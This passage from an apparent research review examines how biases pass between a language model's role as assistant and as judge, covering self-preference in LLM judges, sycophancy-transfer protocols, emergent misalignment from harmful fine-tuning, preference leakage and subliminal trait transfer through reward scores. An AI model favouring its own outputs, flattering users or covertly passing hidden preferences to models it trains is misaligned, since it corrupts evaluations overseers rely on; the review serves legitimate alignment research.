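The existing results give some support to each side. In the 2024 experiments, training GPT-3.5 to pick longer summaries changed its preferences although the training never mentioned authorship, which suggests that picking can be enough. The effects were also weaker in formats further from the judging task, which supports the same explanation because knowledge of who wrote a text should be useful in any format. But Qwen's own answers rose by almost as much after training on single texts, where it only said whether a text was its own, as after training on pairs. A habit of picking from pairs can't fully explain that, though repeatedly saying "this is mine" might also make a model more favourable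 to such text.

Random labels would provide another useful comparison. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,000 pairs of summaries in which the model's own summary was labelled correct, and then on pairs labelled at random. Both sets have the same format, but the random labels carry no information about authorship. The researchers used this comparison to study harmful behaviour rather than judging. On AlpacaEval, it would show how much of the change in rankings comes simply from training on pairs, although it would not separate recognising one's own text from liking it.

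In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2025) use a steering vector, rather than training, to change the model's judgments about whether it wrote a text.

### Claiming a text because it seems good

Recognition and preference can also be hard to separate before any training, because models often claim to have written text they consider good. A model that does this answers "Which did you write?" roughly as if asked "Which is better?" St. Amand and colleagues call this the *quality heuristic* and credit Davidson and colleagues with first reporting it in 2024.

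The researchers measured the heuristic with Elo scores from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model with a higher score wins more of these votes. They subtracted the score of the model that wrote the competing text from the judge's score, and compared this difference with how accurately the judge recognised its own text.

When the judge saw pairs in the user's message, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points of advantage over the other writer. The fitted line gives 60% accuracy against an equally rated writer, about 75% against one rated 100 points lower, and about 45% against one rated 100 points higher. Accuracy below 50% is hard to explain as failed recognition, because a judge that couldn't recognise its own text should guess. It makes sense if the judge is claiming the better text as its own.

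Across the four recognition formats, the Elo difference explained 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy within each judge and kind of text. Eighteen models then judged which text was better, using nearly the same prompt. For pairs, how often a model preferred its own text explained 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition accuracy, depending on the kind of text. For single texts, the range was 4% to 75%, partly because most scores in that format were close to chance.

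The heuristic doesn't seem to account for all recognition. When a judge's own text was paired with text from an equally rated writer, 21 of 23 judges had a fitted accuracy above 50%, counting a model with and without reasoning as two judges. For 17 of those 21, the whole 95% confidence interval was above 50%. Qwen 3.0 80B had the highest estimate, at 78%, and Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning was at 72%.

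Equal Elo scores only show that people rate two models equally. A judge may still prefer its own answers, for instance because their wording is familiar, and label them as its own because it prefers them. The preference would then produce the recognition accuracy above 50%. To rule this out, the judge itself would have to rate the texts equally, which is harder to arrange because its ratings may already include the bias.

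The same problem affects correlations between recognition and preference in ordinary judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests judges that mark answers against a list of criteria, and divides the judges' own answers into those they recognise and those they don't. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio for recognised answers was 1.88, where a value above 1 means that judges favour their own answers. Recognition may lead to favouritism, or judges may identify answers as their own because they already consider them good.

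Fine-tuning on recognition gives stronger evidence than a correlation, since the experimenter decides which text the model learns to claim. But we can't be certain what the fine-tuning changes, because the model may already treat "Is this mine?" and "Is this better?" as nearly the same question. If it does, teaching it that Qwen's text is its own also teaches it that Qwen's text is better. Its rankings would then change without it first recognising an author and favouring the text for that reason.

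### How far recognition is from writing answers

The AlpacaEval results for GPT-OSS and Qwen are evidence that training on a recognition task transfers to judging. The judging prompts differ from the training prompts and the candidate answers stay fixed, yet the model's preference shifts towards whichever text it has learned to label as its own. It is still uncertain how the transfer happens, including what roles authorship, liking and perceived quality play.

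Recognition training is closer to judging than to the assistant's role of writing answers. The model reads existing answers and outputs a verdict about them, and the training prompt for pairs even has the same layout as a prompt asking which text is better. An effect of this training on judging therefore isn't transfer from the assistant role, and a bias that passes between two such similar tasks might not pass from writing to judging.

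St. Amand and colleagues suggest that models might learn to recognise their own text incidentally during post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. There is some evidence that training on material unrelated to recognition can affect it. Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B on material such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and insecure code. In every case but one, the models' ability to pick out their own summaries fell close to chance. However, the fine-tuning may have damaged their ability to answer such questions in general, and recognition got worse rather than better.

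They also found an effect in the other direction. Learning unpopular artistic tastes had made GPT-4.1 misbehave more widely, and training it afterwards to recognise its own text cut its average misalignment score from 0.49 to below 0.1. Training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge worked about as well, so this reduction doesn't depend on recognition. When the training came before the harmful fine-tuning, every method except recognition training sometimes made misalignment substantially worse.

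Recognition training can therefore change how a model answers users, and training on answers can change how well it recognises its own text. Neither result shows how such training affects the model's verdicts. To measure that, researchers would need to train a model only on written answers and then test it as a judge.

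## Training what a model writes, then testing how it judges

To test whether a bias transfers from the assistant role to the evaluator role, the experimenter trains a model on answers to users that all carry a chosen bias, then has it judge answers it didn't write. St. Amand and colleagues used recognition training instead.

### The protocol

Take sycophancy as the bias. A *sycophantic* answer agrees with the user's stated opinion whether or not that opinion is right. To find out whether a model that learns to write such answers also comes to reward them, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

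1. Collect sycophantic answers to users' messages for training. None of them may contain a grade, a comparison or a comment on someone else's answer.
2. Have the same writer produce honest answers of similar length to the same messages, for the control fine-tune.
3. Freeze a candidate pool of answer pairs on new topics, by a different writer. One answer in each pair is sycophantic, and the two are otherwise as alike as possible.
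4. Have the original model judge every pair in both orders. Then train one copy on the sycophantic answers and one on the honest answers, and have both judge the same pairs.
5. Give all three judges some pairs with a known right answer, where sycophancy plays no part, to check that they can still judge.
6. Have an unrelated model, which nobody trains, judge the pool as well.
7. Train both copies again with several random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the adapter.

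The pool needs to come from a different model than the training answers because every model has stock phrases. If the same model wrote both, the trained judge might have learned to favor only that model's way of flattering people.

The outside judge shows whether the pool is balanced. If it also tends to pick the sycophantic answers, they may be better in some other way, and any training that sharpened the model's judgment would make the model choose them more often. The outside judge should also give the same verdicts before and after the training. If it doesn't, something else in the setup has changed.

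### An example with 1,000 pairs

In a hypothetical run of this experiment, the pool has 1,000 pairs. For each pair, the experimenter averages the judge's probability for each answer over the two orders and counts the answer with the higher average as the judge's choice.

| Judge | Sycophantic answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Original model | 50% |
| Copy trained on sycophantic answers | 62% |
| Copy trained on honest answers (control) | 54% |
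| Outside judge | 50% |

The sycophantic copy's rate rose by 12 points, but the control's rose by 4, so the estimated transfer is 8 points. If all the verdicts are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{1000}+\frac{0.54\times 0.46}{1000}}\approx 0.022$$

The 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about 4 points, so it runs from roughly 4 to 12.

The verdicts aren't independent, because both copies judge the same pairs. Suppose the copies disagree on 200 pairs. The sycophantic copy alone chooses the sycophantic answer in 140, and the control alone does so in the other 60. The difference is still 80 pairs, or 8 points, but a paired calculation gives an interval of less than 3 points on either side. If many of the pairs share a topic, the interval should be wider than that.

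All these intervals describe two particular trained copies. Another seed would produce two different copies, and perhaps a different transfer. With *K* pairs of training runs and *N* pairs of answers, the variance of the average estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N}$$

where the two σ terms are the spread between training runs and the spread between answer pairs. Increasing the pool to 100,000 pairs would shrink the first interval from about 4 points to 0.4, but it would do nothing about the first term. With only one pair of runs, the experimenter can't even estimate how large that term is.

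Suppose the experimenter trains four more pairs of copies, and the five estimates are 8, 1, 13, 4 and −1 points. The average is 5, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 12. The five pairs together are therefore compatible with no transfer, even though the first pair seemed to show it clearly. Ten pairs with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 4 points on either side of the average.

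Sampling also adds noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) evaluated the same trained model five times at each stage and found that *fine-tuning* on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, made a Mistral model's answers to harmful requests more toxic on average and more variable. In one of its examples, a model scolded the user for a harmful request on one attempt and made racist comments on another. With a pairwise judge, the experimenter can avoid this noise by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, but the differences between seeds remain.

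### Controls that aren't neutral

The control's 4-point rise in the example is small by the standards of real experiments. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points in a Llama model and by 31 points in a Qwen model with its reasoning turned off. Although these findings were exploratory, they led the researchers to measure the effect of harmful training data against the correct-advice copies instead of the original models. If the bias under test were tolerance of harmful answers, researchers who used the original model as the baseline could easily mistake this general loosening for transfer.

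A control can also be biased. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that reward models, which score answers for use in training other models, leaned left after being trained on everyday and scientific facts. If an experimenter trains one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and a control copy on plain facts, subtracting the control's result might therefore remove part of the real effect. With right-leaning answers, the same control would make the transfer look too large. One remedy is to train another copy on answers with the opposite slant, which should move the judge's preference the other way.

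Fine-tuning can also change a model's choices by damaging its ability to judge. Suppose the original model picks the sycophantic answer in only 30% of pairs, and fine-tuning leaves a copy unable to judge at all. That copy will choose at random, so its rate will rise to about 50% even though it has no bias toward sycophancy. Researchers who study *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely, have the same difficulty. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses matched benign controls and tries to separate real changes in behaviour from lost ability. In the judging protocol, the pairs with known answers show whether a copy has lost the ability to judge. They need to be about as hard as the main pool, since a damaged judge may still get easy pairs right.

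### Why the judge shouldn't score new text

The pool has to stay frozen because training also changes what a model writes. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on small sets of high-scoring answers and had two outside judges score the model's later answers. Training on only ten clean answers raised the average score one judge gave it from 8.06 to about 8.85. Training on high-scoring answers with added biases produced much smaller gains.

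The study did not train the judge, so the whole rise in scores came from the new text. If Llama had graded its own answers and scored them 0.8 points higher than before, the rise could have looked like a change in its standards. The study trained a model on biased answers, as the protocol requires, but never used that model as a judge.

### Models trained on harmful answers as raters

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole protocol, or even part of it for sycophantic or political answers. It is less certain whether anyone has trained a model on a persona's answers and then tested it as a judge.

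The closest work on political bias is *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), which gave models political personas and had them detect hate speech. With Llama-3.1-8B, left-leaning personas flagged more content than right-leaning ones, regardless of which side the content attacked. With Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, each persona was more sensitive to attacks on its own side. So a model's verdicts can take on a political bias, but here the bias came from the assigned persona, not from training on political answers.

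One partial test covers harmful answers. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, one on insecure code and one each on bad financial, medical, extreme sports, legal and security advice. They trained for one pass through the data, on the responses only, with rank-32 LoRA and a single seed.

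Each copy then answered 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). When a copy answered every question ten times, 65% to 97% of the questions had at least one answer scored 4 or 5, depending on the copy.

Each copy also judged the answers of all the models on the same five-point scale, with its own answers presented as another system's. All six copies rated harmless answers as more harmful than GPT-4o mini did, and harmful answers as less harmful. The copy trained on financial advice was the most extreme. For answers that GPT-4o mini had scored 1, its median rating was about two points higher.

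This could be transfer, since a model that has learned to give harmful advice may treat such advice as normal and find careful answers odd. But a judge that gives everything a 3 will also score the most harmless answers two points too high and the most harmful ones two points too low. Weckauff and colleagues warn that they can't distinguish the pattern from such a drift towards the middle of the scale. GPT-4o mini's mistakes would add to the pattern, because if it wrongly scored a harmful answer 1, any judge that scored the answer correctly would seem to have scored it too high.

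Other results from the same models give some support to the duller explanation. When asked which of two descriptions fitted them better, the copies trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the description of a misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of runs. The other three chose the aligned AI every time, although they also wrote harmful answers. If a malicious persona had produced the strange ratings, we might expect these two groups to rate differently, but all six show much the same pattern. However, the ratings might be more closely related to what a model writes than to how it describes itself.

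The experiment doesn't compare the model with other raters. If the original Qwen model or a copy trained on good advice made the same errors, harmful training would explain little of the problem. A second rating task, such as scoring the grammar of the same answers, would also help identify the cause. Those scores should be compressed too if training damaged the model's use of rating scales, but not if it made the model more tolerant of harm.

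Self-ratings can't replace this test, because a model can describe itself as harmful and still grade other models' harmful answers accurately. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them misbehave. A change in what a model writes also may not affect how it judges. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a tiny set of weights that models need for writing harmful text left their ability to recognise harm largely intact.

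### Training completions or verdicts and testing the other

*RankAlign*, by Rodriguez and colleagues, gives clearer evidence that training one role changes the other, though it measures skill instead of bias. It correlates a model's completions with its Yes-or-No verdicts.

How readily a model writes an answer and how firmly it endorses that answer can correlate across all candidate answers simply because the model knows which ones are right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also measure the correlation among correct answers only. For Gemma-2-2B, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, it was 54.8 for naming a thing's category, 32.8 for finding synonyms in context, 19.4 for trivia, and 6.1 for predicting the last word of a passage. In most of these tasks, how readily the model writes a correct answer only weakly predicts how firmly it will endorse it.

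The team then trained the model in either direction. In their main method, the training prompts are all Yes-or-No questions. The generator's probabilities determine which of two answers should get the stronger Yes, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(u_w-u_l)$$

where *u*<sub>w</sub> is the log-probability of "Yes" for the answer the generator ranks higher, *u*<sub>l</sub> is the same for the other answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the first Yes becomes more likely than the second. The reverse method trains only the completions and takes the desired ranking from the model's verdicts.

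| Task (Gemma-2-2B) | Agreement on correct answers, untrained | After training the verdicts | After training the completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 54.8 | 87.5 | 73.2 |
| Synonyms in context | 32.8 | 67.6 | 29.6 |
| Last word of a passage | 6.1 | 60.0 | 11.3 |
| Trivia | 19.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |

Training the verdicts worked better, raising the correlation by an average of 31.8 points across the models and tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the generator's probabilities are better calibrated to begin with and so make a better guide.

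Results for the untrained role are more useful for measuring transfer. After Gemma-2-2B was trained only on verdicts on trivia answers, it became much worse at producing the right answers itself. Its score, which would be 100 if the right answer always came first, fell from 52.8 to 9.6. Training only on category verdicts did no such harm.

Training only the model's completions also changed its verdicts. On synonyms, the verdicts' AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.86 to 0.72. On trivia, the model output Yes for 64% of correct answers before the training and nearly 100% after. It may have gained knowledge or just become more likely to output Yes. The test can't distinguish the two because the trivia set contained only correct answers.

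In these experiments, training on one kind of prompt clearly changed behaviour on another through the shared weights. They fall short of the protocol, though, because nobody chose a bias and put it into the training answers. The desired ranking of completions came from the model's own verdicts, so the training signal wasn't purely from the assistant role. There was also no control with shuffled rankings to show how much of the change any training of this form would cause. The drop on synonyms is a reason to check a judge's skill, since the model's verdicts became markedly less accurate even though the run didn't train them directly.

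### Chat training and self-preference

Ordinary chat data also teaches a model only how to answer users. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured self-preference before and after such training. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who measured harmful self-preference.)

The DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that a "gold" judgment gives the same answers. The gold judgment combines the votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct awarded itself 52.3% of the wins, while the gold judgment awarded it 54.5%. Its DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, meaning it slightly underrated its own answers. To check the gold judgment, people compared 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. They gave the larger model 63% of the wins, close to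 the gold judgment's 66%, though the human and gold verdicts on individual pairs matched in only 74% of cases.

The score depends on more than the judge's bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues model the chance that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + *b*), where δ is the true quality gap and *b* is the bias, so that

$$\text{DBG}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\right]$$

With a bias of 0.4 and equally good answers, this comes to 9.9 points. If the judge's own answers are much better, with δ = 2, the same bias gives only 3.6 points, because those answers would have won most of the comparisons anyway.

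Guessing also affects the score. A judge that chooses at random gives itself 50% of the wins, so if its answers deserve only 10%, its DBG score is 40 points. This may explain part of why Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

For the training experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraChat-200k, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each model judged its own answers against the other's.

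| Version of the two models | Llama's DBG score | Qwen's DBG score |
|---|---|---|
| Before UltraChat training | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| After UltraChat training | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| The developers' own chat versions | 6.1 | 7.6 |

The paper uses the same model names in the first and last rows, but the first row probably describes the base models, since the team fine-tuned those.

Self-preference was lower when both models were trained on the same data than when each was trained with its developer's own recipe. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that shared data makes the models' answers more alike and brings their judgments closer together. Only the effect on judgments would be a change in the evaluator role, but more similar answers could lower the self-preference scores on their own.

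Style affects the score. In a comparison between the base Llama-3.1-8B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the smaller model's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. Neither judge had received any new training.

To find out whether training on UltraChat changed the judges, the team could have the trained models judge the answers that the base models wrote. Because those answers would be fixed, a fall in Llama's preference for its own old answers would have to come from a change in the judge. The experiment would still need a control fine-tune to show that the content of UltraChat mattered.

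### Judges and their students

A judge can also favour a bias that another model has learned from it. To study preference leakage, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used the base versions of both because the chat versions might already have learned from other models' text. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

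Let *W*<sub>ij</sub> be the win rate that judge *j* gives the student of model *i*, and let *A*<sub>ij</sub> be the average of *W*<sub>ii</sub> and *W*<sub>ij</sub>. The preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right)$$

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% higher than the average for that student, the score is 20%.

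With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Each score is the sum of two judges' favouritism, so it doesn't show which judge is responsible. If every judge favoured only its own student and was neutral between the others, these three scores would imply about 20% for Gemini, 4% for GPT-4o and −4% for Llama. The split is almost the same with Qwen students. But the scores would also look like this if GPT-4o and Llama had similar preferences and each favoured the other's student as much as its own.

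The researchers then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between judge and writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, different instructions | 22.3% |
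| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance conditions, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the answers used to train a new Mistral student. The judge favoured the new student almost as strongly, despite the extra generation of training. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro replaced the original judges in the same-series condition, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro were the judges in the different-series condition. The older models' low bias score may partly reflect weaker judging, since judges that guess will give every student about half the wins.

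The judges don't seem to need to recognize their own students' answers to favor them. When asked to identify those answers, they did about as well as chance or worse. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove those traces, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% if the rewrite removed the original style, and to 9.8% if it removed the original formatting.

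Preference leakage is the shared-data route. The student has its own weights, so training it can't alter the judge. When Mistral learned to write like GPT-4o, GPT-4o stayed the same, but more of the text it judged had features it already favored. No bias passed between two roles of one model. The result still matters for the protocol, because an outside judge could be biased if it is related to the model that wrote the training data or the pool. Li and colleagues found that leakage grew with the share of the related model's text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

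They also trained students on a model's choices instead of its answers. These students first learned from human-written data. GPT-4o or Gemini then picked the better of two answers to each prompt, and the students trained on those picks with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained on the answers themselves.

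## Changing the judge, then measuring the assistant trained on its scores

A bias can also pass from the evaluator role to the assistant role. Developers often train an assistant on a judge's scores, so the assistant will tend to produce more of whatever the judge rewards. This can be something visible, such as a particular word. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) gave reward models pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which contained the word "AI". A reward model trained on biased preference data scored the "AI" answer higher in 76.9% of pairs, while four outside reward models did so in 13% to 30%. An assistant trained on the first model's scores would get higher scores for mentioning AI.

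Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that a judge might even pass on a preference unrelated to the text it scores. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher model with an instruction such as "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers. The experimenter filters out any reference to cats and fine-tunes a copy of the same original model on 10,000 of the sequences. The copy then tends to name cats more often as its favourite animal.

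That student imitates the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, a biased judge only labels the student's own completions, and the student still picks up the judge's traits. That method first subtracts a neutral judge's scores from the biased judge's, which makes the bias stand out. Kim and Choi tested whether a hidden preference also reaches the student in ordinary reinforcement learning, without this subtraction.

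### From scores to an update

They used GRPO, which makes a student's above-average completions more likely and its below-average ones less likely. A penalty limits how far the student drifts from its starting point. Here the judge scores eight completions to each prompt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the *advantage* of completion *i*:

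$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a group's scores have an average of −30 and a standard deviation of 4. A completion that scores −24 has an advantage of 1.5, and one that scores −36 has an advantage of −1.5. Adding ten points to every score would change neither advantage. A judge's preference can therefore affect the student only if it changes how completions in the same group compare.

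### A judge that loves sloths

The students were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each judge was the student's own base model, made to prefer one animal by either a system prompt ("You love sloths", plus one or two similar sentences) or fine-tuning on 400 preference items. The students wrote lists of invented words or lists of numbers such as 3.41. Any list that broke the format or contained the animals' names got the lowest score in its group.

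The judge scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to it, rather than by writing a verdict. A list therefore scored well if the judge would have been likely to write it.

One result shows why Kim and Choi compare twin students whose judges like different animals. When Llama students wrote numbers, the log-likelihood of "sloth" minus that of "lemur" fell by 0.59 under the judge that liked sloths. On its own, this looks as if the judge had put the student off sloths. But under the judge that liked lemurs it fell by 0.77. Both students had moved towards lemurs for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite animal, and the sloth judge's student had moved less. The transfer score is half the difference:

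$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\,[-0.59-(-0.77)]=0.09$$

### Transfer in 18 of 46 cells

Two students, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals give 48 combinations, or cells. Kim and Choi excluded two cells before applying any judge because fewer than a third of the student's lists were valid. The other 46 each had 8 to 28 pairs of runs.

Transfer was statistically significant in 17 cells at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. One more cell just missed that threshold, at 5.6%, and Kim and Choi count it among their 18 established cells. All 18 moved in the judge's direction, and six used only numbers. A stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between the cells, leaves ten cells significant at a false-discovery rate of 10%. The 28 cells not counted as established may still contain effects too small to detect.

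In one of the 18 cells, the text wasn't entirely neutral. Early in training, 13% to 18% of the lists contained words such as "squishy" or "slithery", and one of the two judges favored slugs. Leaving this cell out doesn't affect the significance of the other 17.

The effects are small. The average transfer score in the established cells is 0.035, so the ratio between the likelihoods of the two animal names differs by a factor of *e*<sup>0.07</sup>, or about 1.07, between the paired students. If "sloth" and "lemur" are equally likely for one student, "sloth" is about 7% more likely than "lemur" for the other.

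In many cells where transfer was established, the answers the students gave did not change. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve cells and found shifts towards the judge's animal in two, of about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift is significant after correction for testing twelve cells, and transfer wasn't established in one of the two cells.

### Removing only the judges' disagreement

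The clearest evidence that the judge's preference causes the transfer comes from changing the reward. In two cells, both judges scored every list during training. Kim and Choi split each reward into the average of the two scores, *c*, and half their difference, *s*, then trained on

$$r=c+\alpha s$$

The reward is the original one when α = 1. When α = 0, both students get the same reward, and the animal preferences no longer distinguish them.

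Setting α to 0 changed the transfer score from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. The students still moved about as far from their starting point and wrote about as many valid lists, so weaker training can't explain the drop. Doubling the difference did not reliably increase transfer. The score rose in one cell and fell in the other, and neither change was significant with eight pairs of runs per cell.

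The preference transferred about as much when fixed values in the same order replaced the eight scores in each group, so the order was enough to transfer it.

### Four stages between the judge and the answer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail.

| Stage | What has to happen | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | Judges with different animals score the same lists differently, beyond ordinary variation between judges | Present in 45 of 46 cells |
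| Absorption | The lists a judge favours are ones that push the student towards its animal | Varied in size and direction |
| Transfer | The pushes add up over 80 updates | Established in 18 cells |
| Behaviour | The shift reaches the words the student would use in an answer | Rare in sampled answers |

How a judge's bias shows up in its scores depends on incidental features of the lists. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With lists of numbers, judges slightly preferred larger or smaller values depending on their animal, but this was unrelated to the animal's real size.

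Absorption takes more explaining. Learning to write a certain list changes weights that the student also uses to talk about animals, so it slightly changes the student's preference between the two animals. For list *i*, let *k*<sub>i</sub> measure how much more likely the list becomes when the weights move towards the first animal, and let *d*<sub>i</sub> be half the difference between the two judges' advantages. At the first update, transfer is roughly

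$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_i d_i k_i$$

where η is the learning rate. Suppose the sloth judge gives a list an advantage of 0.6 and the lemur judge gives it 0.2, so *d* is 0.2. If *k* is positive, the sloth judge's extra support pushes the student towards sloths. If *k* is negative, the same support pushes it towards lemurs.

This explains some of the variation between cells. In 35 cells where eight versions of each judge scored the same lists, average absorption correlated with transfer at 0.49. But the cell with the highest absorption showed almost no transfer. Using absorption to predict which cells would show transfer was right 57% of the time, while always predicting no transfer was right 61% of the time. The student's own lists change during training, and the alignment can grow, vanish or reverse.

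The last stage can fail because the preference measure and a real answer may use different forms of the name. In one cell, transfer extended to the capitalised singular that starts a direct answer, such as "Warbler", and sampled answers shifted slightly. The sloth and lemur cell had more transfer, but neither the capitalised form nor the sampled answers shifted.

### Holding a preference without passing it on

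Kim and Choi separately fine-tuned judges on comparisons that always named both animals and differed only in which one was preferred. These judges showed the right preference on new comparisons, but emission was only a quarter to two fifths as strong as with the original judges, and the positive transfer disappeared. The average score in three cells was −0.017, against 0.023 for the original judges on the same seeds. A judge that prefers sloths in answers to questions about sloths does not necessarily rank lists of syllables in a way that shifts the student toward that preference.

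When the judges' prompt said "You hate" instead of "You love", most of their preferences for number size stayed the same. Kim and Choi retrained students in six cells using different judge prompts. "You love" produced transfer in five cells, "You hate" in three, and "You have read about" in two. In one cell, a judge told to hate otters moved the Qwen student towards otters about as much as a judge told to love them.

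So the student partly learns an association with the animal's name, at least when the judge's preference comes from a prompt. It seems misleading to describe everything it learns from the judge as the judge's liking for the animal. The intervention on the reward shows that the differences between the judges' scores cause the transfer, but not that those scores express a preference.

### Judges built on other models

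Kim and Choi then kept the students and replaced the judges. The third column below shows how closely the animal-related difference in the new judges' scores matches the difference in scores from the student's own model.

| Judge | Cells with emission | Correlation with own-model judges | Cells with established transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own model | 45 of 46 | n/a | 18 of 46 |
| Other family, 1 to 2 billion parameters | 45 of 46 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0 of 46 |
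| Same family, 8 billion parameters | 46 of 46 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0 of 8 |
| Other family, 8 billion parameters | 44 of 46 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0 of 8 |

The new judges' scores still depended on their animal, and the students still changed during training. But each model associates different lists with an animal, so the lists a Qwen judge scores highest are mostly not the ones that would move a Llama student towards the same animal. The exception is letters in the animal's name, which judges of both families score highly.

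Average transfer across all 46 cells, weighted by precision, was 0.016 with own-model judges and 0.002 with the other family's small judges. The paired difference is clearly above zero with this weighting, but its 95% interval just includes zero when all cells count equally. The evidence from the 8B judges is weaker because Kim and Choi trained only eight cells with them and chose cells where transfer had already appeared, which probably inflates the transfer measured with own-model judges in that comparison.

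Being from the same family wasn't enough here, although in preference leakage, judges favoured students that had learned from related models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that early attempts at subliminal learning between different models also mostly failed when the training text was numbers, but later work succeeded with natural language. Using a judge from another family should therefore weaken this hidden route, but it won't remove a bias towards visible features that both families reward.

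### Harsh, rude and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges prompted to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and paired them with judges prompted to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. The experiment had twelve cells, each with 40 pairs of runs.

By the last update, six cells showed significant transfer, four in the judge's direction and two against it. The effect size below is the average transfer divided by its standard deviation across pairs of runs. The last column gives significant changes, at any point in training, in the student's probability of picking the judge's trait in a forced choice. Kim and Choi calculated this probability from the likelihoods of the possible answers, without sampling any.

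| Qwen student writes | Judge's trait | Final effect size | Change in implied choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Rude | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.75 to +1.00 |
| Invented words | Harsh | +0.95 | +0.31 to +0.66 |
| Invented words | Persuasive | +0.42 | None |
| Numbers | Rude | −0.57 | +0.47 to +0.66 |
| Numbers | Harsh | +0.62 | None |
| Numbers | Persuasive | −0.41 | −0.81 to −0.62 |

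Among the Llama cells, only the persuasive judge with numbers produced significant final transfer (+0.51), and it didn't change the implied choice.

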